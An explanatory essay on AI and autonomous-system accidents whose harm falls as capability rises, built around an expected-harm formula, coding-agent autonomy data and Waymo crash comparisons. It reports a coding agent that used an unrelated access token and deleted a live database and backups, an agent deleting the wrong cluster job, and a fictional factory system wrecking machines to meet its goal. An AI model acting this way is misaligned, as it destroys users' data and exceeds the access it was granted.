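# Harms that shrink as AI capability grows: accidents from unreliable autonomous systems

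## What it means for a harm to shrink as capability grows

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that carry out tasks without a person approving every step, such as thermostats, trading programs, driverless taxis and AI agents. AI agents are language models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a payment account. Better autonomous systems would cause less of the harm that comes from doing a task badly, but they could cause more of the harm that takes skill.

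A coding agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms, caused harm by doing a task badly. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship AI model. During routine work, it ran into a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the company's cloud provider. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test copy of the software. The deletion erased the live database and the backups in nine seconds, though the founder later confirmed that the data had been recovered. Futurism cautions that the founder's account relies heavily on the agent's own explanation of its actions, so the wrong guess is only the likely cause.

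To break into a company's server, an agent has to find a weakness in the server's software, write code to exploit it, and get past any remaining defences. A clumsy agent that tries this will fail at one of the steps, and the server stays safe.

A harm shrinks with capability if making the system better at its task, while its aim and autonomy stay fixed, lowers the expected harm per task. It grows if the expected harm rises. A better coding agent would have checked what else was on the volume before deleting it, so the loss of the database is a shrinking harm. The break-in is a growing harm because a better intruder gets in more often.

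The test applies to one route to harm at a time, and a single incident can contain several. The PocketOS agent guessed wrongly, but it also searched for an access token (a digital key) and used one from a file unrelated to its task. This second failure is overreach, meaning an action the user did not authorise, taken to complete the assigned task. Greater skill would have corrected the guess, but its effect on the overreach is less clear. A better agent may find stray tokens more easily, and may also be more likely to see that it should leave them alone.

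### Capability, competence, autonomy and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at its best. Researchers usually measure it as average success on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks. They sometimes also measure a time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. Competence, a narrower concept, is how well a system does a particular task under the conditions in which people use it. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a hypothetical phone app that detects skin cancer accurately in field tests with mainly northern European data, but misses cancers on dark skin once millions of Americans rely on it. The app is as capable as it was in the tests, but it is less competent because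 its task now includes people whose skin it never learned to assess.

Autonomy is how much a system may do before a person approves, checks or can stop it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a decision that developers make, and grades it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A mediocre agent that runs unattended on simple work can therefore have more autonomy than one with excellent benchmark scores that must consult its user before each action. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from the range of tools an agent can use, since an agent with access to a whole computer may still have to ask before every step. The fixed-autonomy test therefore has to keep permissions fixed too. Otherwise a change in what the agent can access would look like an effect of its skill.

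In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at ExxonMobil, make a similar split for agents used inside a large company. They rate what an agent can do on one five-step scale and what the company allows it to do on another. The capability rating only sets an upper limit on permission, so an agent able to complete open-ended work may still have to wait for approval. Somebody has to enforce that limit, because nothing in the software stops an administrator from giving full rights to an agent that is not capable enough for the work.

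People often conflate capability and autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, notes that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a high autonomy rating may only reflect the agent's skill. A system can become more skilled without any loss of oversight, but as *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) points out, it gains autonomy only as outside direction and oversight become weaker or less frequent.

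Automated road vehicles differ in how much human oversight they need. In driver assistance, Level 2 on the scale of the engineering body SAE (2021), the system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must supervise it constantly and take over when safety requires. In driverless operation, Level 4, no human has to take over, but the system drives only within set areas and conditions.

Autonomy and competence can occur separately, even in ordinary machines. A thermostat is autonomous and competent because it switches the heating on and off correctly all winter without human input, though it can do nothing else. A chess engine that suggests moves is extremely capable but has no autonomy, because the player has to make the moves. A weak AI agent that has administrator rights, with nobody reviewing its commands, is autonomous and incompetent. This is the combination that produces harms that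 shrink as capability grows.

Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, and how limited the damage is when it fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take these four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering, and measure them separately from average success. To measure consistency, they run an agent several times on each task, take its success rate *s* on that task, and average (2*s* − 1)² over all tasks. Suppose two agents both succeed in 80% of their runs. One always succeeds at 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other 20, so its *s* is 1 or 0 on every task and its consistency score is 1. The other succeeds in 80% of its runs on every task, so its score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. The first agent's owner can learn which 20 tasks to keep it away from, while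 the second agent's owner can't predict which runs will fail.

The remaining dimensions are robustness, predictability and safety. A robust agent keeps working when a tool times out or a user rephrases a request. A predictable agent's confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right in about 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence, for example, and its user can tell when to check its work. Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly, as how often an agent breaks a constraint and how bad the result is.

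### Expected harm as a product

The harm to expect from a system's errors over a year is the product of four factors:

H = N × p × u × L

N is exposure, the number of actions the system takes or miles it drives on its own in the year. A hundred driverless taxis that each cover 50,000 miles have an exposure of five million miles.

The second factor, p, is the probability of an error per action (or per mile, if N is in miles). An agent that sends one command in 200 to the wrong place has p = 0.005.

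The uncaught share, u, is the fraction of errors that no person or safeguard stops or reverses before they do harm. If drivers correct nine out of ten of a driver-assistance system's bad steering decisions in time, u is 0.1. Undoing errors in time also lowers u. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a coding agent commits changes to a source-control repository, which keeps the earlier versions, so a developer can undo a bad change. Nobody can undo a bad command that an agent sends to an industrial chemical process.

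L is the mean loss per uncaught error, and it depends on what the system can access. A mistaken delete command may take a developer ten minutes to fix in a test copy of a database, but the same command may erase a business's reservations if it runs in the live one.

In an invented example, an agent issues 10,000 commands a year without approval and gets one in 200 wrong. Staff and safeguards catch four in five of these errors, and each uncaught error costs $3,000 on average. Of the 50 errors a year, 10 go uncaught, so the expected harm is $30,000 a year. Dividing by N, the number of commands a year, gives p × u × L, or $3 per command. Multiplying that by the number of commands in a task gives the expected harm per task, which the fixed-autonomy test uses. Annual harm also depends on N, so one measure can rise while the other falls.

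The equation holds by definition, because u is a share of errors and L is an average over uncaught errors only. It doesn't determine how the factors behave, and they may well change together when a system improves.

Engineers have long used a shorter version. Rabanser and colleagues compute their safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity, following Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 formulation of risk. Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Decomposition*, an undated online guide to the risks of handing work to AI systems, does the same with dollar figures. In its illustrative example, a component that deploys code has a 0.049 probability of releasing buggy code, at a damage of $20,000, for an expected loss of $980. Such two-factor calculations combine p and u into one number. A 4.9% chance of harm could belong to a component that errs 4.9% of the time with nobody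 checking, or to one that errs 49% of the time while reviewers catch nine errors in ten. The calculated risk is the same, but the second component's risk rises tenfold if the reviewers stop checking.

A thousand losses of $30 and a single loss of $30,000 give the same expected harm, H, though a small firm might survive only the small ones. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would conceal an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. H also includes only harm from errors, so a successful break-in, which is not an error relative to the agent's aim, needs separate treatment. So do interaction effects, which are outcomes that several systems produce by responding to one another and that no single system's error explains.

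### Where the distinction comes from

By 2019, writers on AI policy commonly sorted risks into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly when their motives are malicious, and accidents as harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. They found these categories too narrow because both focus attention on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. They added a structural perspective, which covers how technology shapes the incentives and competition around it and how these in turn shape the technology.

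Their main example of an accident with structural causes is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. In the product above, commentators attributed the crash to p, but much of the cause was u, which the engineers had raised by switching off the brake. Capability still mattered indirectly, because the engineers would have had less reason to switch off the brake if the car had been less prone to brake unnecessarily.

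Arnold and Toner divided accidents into failures of robustness, specification and assurance. A robustness failure occurs when unusual inputs make the system malfunction, and it fits the idea of shrinking harm well. An assurance failure occurs when people cannot adequately monitor or control the system. Specification failures, in which the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator meant, fit the idea badly. In one of the brief's fictional scenarios, the operators of a chip factory tell their software to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line, and it destroys the machines upstream so that there is nothing to package. A system that was better at finding ways to meet a stated goal could be more likely to cause such an outcome, unless it was also better at working out what the operators wanted.

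Arnold and Toner wrote that future versions of AI might have fewer accidents, but that this was not guaranteed. They added that organisations might keep older versions in service for decades, just as old government software written in the programming language COBOL still runs today. More capable AI can therefore reduce accidents only where organisations install it.

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made the most direct argument for paying attention to systems that do not work. They objected that scholars and policymakers tend to discuss the dangers of AI on the assumption that it works as advertised. From a database of over 800 cases, compiled with help from journalism professionals, they selected 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology led to the reported harm. In one case, a Michigan program called MIDAS falsely flagged over 20,000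 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of the accused had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. The collection shows that such failures are varied and that the damage can last for years, though reported cases cannot establish how common the failures are.

The paper's taxonomy includes a kind of failure that does not shrink as capability grows. Alongside engineering failures, failures after deployment and false claims about what a product can do, it lists impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a person's face. Improving the system does not help with these tasks, because the data have no plausible connection to what it is supposed to predict. The paper is less useful on harms that grow with capability. It calls fears of losing control of a highly intelligent system extremely premature, a judgement about the AI of 2022 that does not carry over to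 later agents. Its main concern also appears in an official assessment, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which lists problems of product functionality among the risks from malfunctions.

The Delegation Risk Framework comes closest to the distinction between shrinking and growing harm. It divides the risk of delegating work into accidents, in which the system fails to achieve the intended goal, and defection, in which the system in effect works towards something other than the interests of the person it serves. It argues that accident risk generally falls with capability while defection risk may rise, but it offers no measurements. Its categories also depend on what the system is pursuing, whereas the fixed-autonomy test depends on what happens when skill increases, so the two can classify the same harm differently. An agent that breaks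 into a rival's server because its user asked for the files has not defected from its user, yet the harm grows with its skill.

The word "accident" is ambiguous because people also use it for catastrophic misalignment, in which a highly capable AI pursues goals its designers never wanted. In the comments under Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), Steven Byrnes applies it to every bad outcome in which an artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broadly human-level abilities, does things its designers did not want, up to killing every human. An AI would need great competence to do that, so this kind of "accident" is more like the break-in than the deleted database. Krueger objects to the word for a different reason. He thinks it suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and so excuses developers who ignored an obvious risk. Several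 commenters disagreed, and Byrnes pointed to the Three Mile Island accident, for which the official commission assigned plenty of blame. Developers can be negligent whether a harm shrinks or grows with capability, so this disagreement does not affect which harms shrink.

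## When fewer errors mean less total harm

Suppose a new version of a coding agent makes a quarter as many errors per command. If its owners then use it for four times as many commands, they get as many errors as before. If they also check its work less, and the share of errors that go uncaught doubles, the harm doubles too. A better system lowers total harm only if the error probability falls by a larger factor than the combined rise in exposure, the share of errors uncaught and the loss per error.

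Taking logarithms of H = N × p × u × L turns the product into a sum. Writing Δ for the change from the old version to the new one gives

Δln H = Δln N + Δln p + Δln u + Δln L

Total harm falls when the left side is negative, which means that

−Δln p > Δln N + Δln u + Δln L

For small changes, a change in the logarithm is almost the same as a percentage change, so an upgrade that cuts errors by 5% lowers total harm if the other three factors rise by less than about 5% combined. For large changes, it is safer to compare ratios, because percentages are misleading when a 50% cut in errors cancels a 100% rise in use.

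Harm per action does not depend on N, so it decreases whenever the weaker condition −Δln p > Δln u + Δln L holds. Under the fixed-autonomy test, u and L are unlikely to change much, so a fall in p is usually enough to reduce harm per action.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a company's old system takes 10,000 actions a year and gets 2% of them wrong. Staff miss one error in ten, and each missed error costs $500. A better system gets only 0.5% wrong, so the company gives it 100,000 actions a year. Staff may keep checking as before, or they may relax and miss half the errors.

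| | Actions | Errors | Uncaught | Harm per year | Harm per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 10,000 | 2% | 10% | $10,000 | $1.00 |
| Better system, same checks | 100,000 | 0.5% | 10% | $25,000 | $0.25 |
| Better system, weaker checks | 100,000 | 0.5% | 50% | $125,000 | $1.25 |

If the checks stay the same, harm falls per action but rises in total. The error probability falls by a factor of 4 while exposure rises by a factor of 10, so annual harm rises to two and a half times its old level. With weaker checks, harm rises on both measures, because the share of errors that go uncaught rises fivefold, which more than cancels the fourfold fall in error probability. To bring annual harm back to $10,000, the error probability would have to fall to 0.2% with the old checks and to 0.04% with the weaker ones.

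This would still count as a shrinking harm under the fixed-autonomy test, because the extra damage per action comes from weaker oversight and not from the system's skill. That is the correct cause, but the company still loses $125,000.

### Why the other factors tend to rise

*Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that people will use more capable AIs more, give them wider access and supervise them less. The paper is about AIs that deliberately work against their developers, but the same reasoning applies equally to unintentional mistakes. People keep current AIs out of high-stakes work mostly because the AIs are not good enough for it, and once they are, running them at scale without supervision is very productive.

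As a system gets better, people use it for more tasks, which gives it more chances to make errors. A larger share of those errors goes uncaught, because people who rarely find an error have less reason to look for one, and because the errors that remain may be harder to spot. Each error also does more harm when the system has wider permissions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent whose user told it to "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. With access to the whole cluster, such an agent can delete a colleague's job. Wider permissions also increase the harm that a skilled system can do on purpose.

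Even the error probability p can rise again, because it is an average over the tasks people delegate. If users give a better agent harder tasks, its average error rate may stay level even though it has improved at every task.

A company can limit these increases by capping the number of actions, keeping permissions narrow or adding an automatic check. A drop in p then reduces total harm by more than it otherwise would.

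### Three possible curves

Total harm could keep falling as capability rises, most likely where use has little room to grow. For example, a building needs only one heating controller, however good controllers become.

Harm could also rise and then fall, if use grows fastest as the system becomes worth using, then levels off. Suppose each new version halves the error probability, while exposure triples, triples again, rises by 50% and then by 10%. If the other factors stay constant, harm goes from 100 to 150, 225, 169 and 93. It starts to fall once exposure less than doubles with each version, because the halving of errors then outweighs the extra use.

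On the third curve, harm per task falls but total harm keeps rising, because exposure always grows faster than errors decline. Early on, this curve looks the same as one that will later turn down. A count of accidents cannot distinguish the two, and neither can a falling error rate, which is compatible with all three curves. Telling them apart requires figures for several successive versions on a comparable mix of tasks: how many actions the system took, how many went wrong, how many of those errors somebody caught, and how much harm the rest caused. If total harm were approaching a peak, exposure would grow more slowly while the error probability kept falling at the same pace.

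### How exposure has grown in driving

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes running totals of its mileage, which show how much its weekly driving has grown. Waymo (2023) reviewed its first million driverless miles in February 2023. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, counted 7.14 million by the end of that October, an average of under 200,000 miles a week. CleanTechnica reported 127 million miles through September 2025 (*Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025) and more than 220 million through March 2026 (*Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update*, 2026). Over those six months Waymo averaged about 3.6 million miles a week, roughly twenty times the 2023 figure.

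Growth then seems to slow to about 3.9 million miles a week since March, bringing the total on Waymo's safety hub to 271.3 million through June 2026. That total understates recent growth because it covers only five areas and leaves out newer cities such as Dallas and Houston. Capability is also only one reason for the expansion, which needed regulators' approval and a lot of money, including the $16 billion investment round that Waymo (2026) announced in February.

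The injury crash rate did not fall by the roughly twentyfold needed to keep the number of injury crashes level. The rate was 0.41 per million miles in Kusano and colleagues' early data and is 0.67 over the hub's whole record. The early rate is based on about three crashes, too few to tell whether the rate has changed. At those rates, the 2023 fleet would have had one injury crash roughly every 14 weeks, and the 2026 fleet would have two or three a week. These figures include crashes that other drivers caused, so they overstate harm from Waymo's own errors.

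Over a shorter period, collisions per mile did fall by enough to outweigh the growth in miles. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses data from the state's regulator to compare the second and third quarters of 2026. Waymo's miles in California rose by 18%, but its collisions fell by 31%, from 291 to 201. Collisions per mile therefore fell by about 42%. The regulator counts any contact, however minor, so the figures don't measure the loss per collision. Better software may not be the whole explanation for the fall, since Waymo had suspended freeway driving for part of both quarters.

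### How use and automatic approval have grown in coding

The most detailed public figures on coding agents come from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code and so has a commercial interest in the results. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. In a later analysis of sessions up to April, Anthropic found that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. It also found that coding agents were active in more than twice the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub as in late 2025.

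The autonomy study also measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median stayed at around 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, the duration rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suggests that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. People can evidently grant more autonomy without waiting for a more capable model.

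During the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. People who like to let an agent run may be more likely to reach 750 sessions, which could explain part of the difference. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That can work when an agent is slowly taking a wrong approach, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which left little time to step in.

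Later figures suggest that many approvals were a formality. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and that share was rising by about one percentage point a week.

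Replacing human approval with an automatic classifier can also lower the share of errors that go uncaught. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers failed to stop 86.4% of these commands, while a classifier missed 11% of the same ones. That difference is large enough to offset a nearly eightfold rise in exposure. The testers were not working on their own code, though, and may have cared less about damage to it. On 52 risky actions from real sessions, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17%, and Anthropic warned against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

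Loss per error is harder to track. The autonomy study estimated that only 0.8% of actions by agents on Anthropic's public programming interface were irreversible, but this is a single snapshot, and Claude classified the actions. The study does not report how many actions went wrong or how much loss they caused. For agents that other companies build on the interface, Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests into one session, so it cannot work out harm per task. Use of coding agents is clearly growing, but these figures are not enough to show which of the three curves the agents follow.

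### Whether total harm is the right measure

Waymo asks readers to judge it by crashes per mile, because a growing fleet will have more collisions even if each mile becomes safer. A count of the fleet's crashes also leaves out the crashes that human drivers would have had. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. If that is right, there are fewer injuries on the road overall, even as the fleet's own crash total grows.

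When a system takes over N actions from people, total harm changes by N × (h − b), where h is the system's harm per action, p × u × L, and b is the harm per action when a person does the work. Suppose that in the invented example an employee's mistakes cost $2.00 per action. The old system then prevents $10,000 of harm a year, and the better system with the same checks prevents $175,000. With weaker checks, the better system still prevents $75,000, although its own errors cost 12.5 times as much as the old system's.

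This is a good objection to using total harm to decide whether to deploy a system at all. But it assumes that each action replaces one a person would have taken. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. Total miles rose by 18%, but miles with a rider rose by only about 5%. Human taxi drivers also drive without passengers, so some of these miles replace human driving. A mile that replaces nobody's driving adds its full risk, h, and the same goes for an agent's work that no employee would have done. Such work may still be worth its risk, but only because of its other benefits, since it prevents no human error.

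Total harm also matters to people who get none of the benefit, such as a cyclist hit by an empty taxi, and to insurers and emergency services, which have to plan for the number of accidents. Comparing a system with human error can also make it look acceptable when it is badly supervised. The company with weaker checks is $75,000 better off than if its employees did the work, but it would have gained another $100,000, before the cost of checking, if its staff had kept catching nine errors in ten.

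## How driverless taxis compare with human drivers

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to correct it, so its crash rate shows how well the system drives by itself. Remote staff can give a Waymo car extra information when it signals for help, but they don't sit ready to brake. Police have logged human drivers' crashes for decades, and governments estimate how far people drive. Researchers can therefore estimate harm per mile for both the system and the humans it replaces, which is rarely possible for other autonomous systems.

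### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo starts from the crash reports that the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to file for automated vehicles since 2021. From these it takes the crashes that injured anyone, those that seriously injured or killed anyone, and those that set off an airbag. The worst injury to any person decides the category, so an injured cyclist counts as much as an injured passenger. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was properly parked, because police databases don't count such vehicles either.

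The headline figures exclude minor bumps. People rarely report these, but Waymo does. In about 41% of the crashes it reports (excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Counts of minor crashes are also hard to compare over time. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some crashes with under $1,000 of damage (Waymo, 2025), so a later drop in the count may reflect the new rule.

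Waymo estimates the crash rate of human drivers from state police records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles, and the second rate is comparable with a count of one company's cars. Nationally, there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing Waymo with the lower figure would make it look about 1.7 times worse than it is.

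Waymo then adjusts the human injury-crash rate for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. Waymo does not adjust the rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

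The other adjustment is for location. The benchmark is an average of human crash rates in different areas, weighted by the share of Waymo's miles driven in each. Phoenix has 34% of Waymo's miles and a human rate of 1.95 injury crashes per million miles, while San Francisco has 30% of the miles and a rate of 6.71. Including Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta gives the overall benchmark of 3.77. Waymo applies the same weighting to small areas within each city. It does not adjust for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

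Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. Fault is a legal judgement, and counting only at-fault crashes could leave out those where a driverless car brakes oddly and another vehicle hits it from behind.

Human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, so nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes. Waymo assumes that crashes occur independently at a steady average rate (a Poisson process) and computes an exact 95% confidence interval for its own rate. For the percentage difference, it uses a binomial interval based on the share of all crashes, Waymo's and humans' combined, that would be Waymo's if both crashed at the same rate.

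### The latest figures

Waymo's most recent update, from September 2026, covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June. The crash counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo published.

| Crashes | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

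The 95% figure is based on only three crashes. That count is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the true reduction could be as low as about 85%, which would still be large, or as high as 99%. The crash count may also rise, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only after it obtains a police report confirming the injury.

Waymo's advantage varies widely by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. They had two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72 expected, and seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was only 48% for front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected. These make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

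Earlier studies found much the same pattern over fewer miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 7.1 million miles. The same team's peer-reviewed follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into eleven types. According to Human Progress, the follow-up found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 93% fewer involving a single vehicle, 92% fewer with pedestrians, and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists.

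Insurance claims are a different kind of evidence, because the people who file them have no interest in making Waymo look safe. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared Waymo's liability claims per mile with those of human drivers in the same zip codes. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims and no bodily-injury claims. Their second study covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that property-damage claims in that study were 88% lower, and bodily-injury claims 92% lower, than for the driving population as a whole.

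The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of 977 incidents that all operators reported between mid-2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Of the 736 that were real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, only 22% met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these police-reportable crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

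### A low rate or a falling one

These figures show that Waymo's cars crash much less often than people do, but not that the cars are improving. Waymo pools all its miles since 2020, so each update to the figures averages many versions of the software. Waymo explains that splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes in each part for a reliable comparison.

The reduction in injury crashes has stayed nearly constant as mileage has grown. It was 80% at 7.1 million miles, and 82% at 170.7 million, 220 million and 271.3 million. The crash rate is higher than in Kusano and colleagues' early data, but Waymo widened its definition of an injury crash in October 2024 to include injuries of unknown severity, so the two rates measure slightly different things.

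Subtracting one Waymo update from the next gives the crash rate for the period between them. In the four cities included in Waymo's figures for both December 2025 and June 2026, the cars had about 122 injury crashes in their first 170.7 million miles and about 53 in the next 92 million. The rate fell from 0.71 to about 0.58 per million miles. The human benchmark also fell, from 3.90 to about 3.28, so the reduction relative to humans stayed at 82%. The most likely reason both rates fell is that the cars drove more in places where everyone crashes less. With so few crashes, the fall in Waymo's own rate could also be due to chance.

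Teoh and colleagues' yearly figures hint more strongly at improvement. Waymo's police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, and its injury crashes fell from 0.66 to 0.20, while the human rates barely changed. But the 2023 rates are based on only 16 crashes, six of them with injuries, and the researchers conclude only that Waymo is maintaining its level of safety as it expands.

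*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) looked for an industry-wide trend in the rate of autonomous vehicle incidents. It divided 39 reported incidents, some of them outside California, by the 23.4 million miles driven in California between December 2020 and November 2024. The rate declined, but the decline was not statistically significant.

Waymo's software may still be improving even though its reduction in crashes has stayed flat. Some of the extra skill may have gone into harder driving, such as airport trips and new cities. Other road users also cause most of the remaining crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of its 64 crashes. Avoiding all ten would have lowered Waymo's rate from 1.28 to 1.08 crashes per million miles and increased its advantage over human drivers only from 68% to 73%. Better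 defensive driving could prevent some of the other 54 crashes, but a car stopped at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

### What the record shows about deaths

People care most about deaths, but deaths are so rare that they are the hardest outcome to measure. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that the miles needed for a comparison depend on how often an event occurs and how much the two drivers differ. A few million miles are enough to compare minor collisions but not fatal crashes.

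If a system's true rate is *r* deaths per mile and deaths occur independently, the probability of no deaths in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, because −ln 0.05 = 3.0. So after *n* miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a system would need to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show it was at least as safe. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet would take about 16 months at the four million miles a week that Waymo (2026) reports.

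Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall just short of that threshold and include at least one death. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. The Waymo car does not seem to have caused this death, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include it. Waymo has had three crashes with serious injury or death, so on current figures between one and three of its crashes have been fatal.

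Each fatal crash loosens the bound. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one such crash, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

| Fatal crashes | Upper bound per 100 million miles, after 271.3 million miles | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 | Miles needed to show a rate below 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 275 million | 135 million |
| 1 | 1.7 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 2.3 | 580 million | 285 million |
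| 3 | 2.9 | 710 million | 350 million |

The last column uses a fairer benchmark, because the figure of 1.09 covers all American roads, including freeways, and counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads in Waymo's areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six human-driven vehicles would have been in fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has covered. If only one Waymo vehicle has been in a fatal crash, we can say with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate. With two, the confidence would be slightly below 95%.

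The record on deaths favours Waymo but is inconclusive, and Waymo itself says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In the simulation, replacing the driver who started the crash with Waymo's software prevented every collision, and replacing the other driver prevented 82%. A company's simulation is weaker evidence than results from real driving. The large reduction in serious injuries is more persuasive, because fatal crashes have much in common with those that cause serious injuries.

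### Objections to the comparison

Waymo supplies most of the data and wrote or co-wrote much of the analysis. Quartz reports that critics therefore want more independent evaluations. The IIHS study partly addresses this concern, and anyone can check Waymo's crash counts against the federal reports. But the IIHS researchers had to use Waymo's own mileage figures, which no national rule requires it to publish. Even if Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, the reduction in injury crashes would be 80% instead of 82%. The advantage would disappear only if Waymo had overstated its miles more than fivefold.

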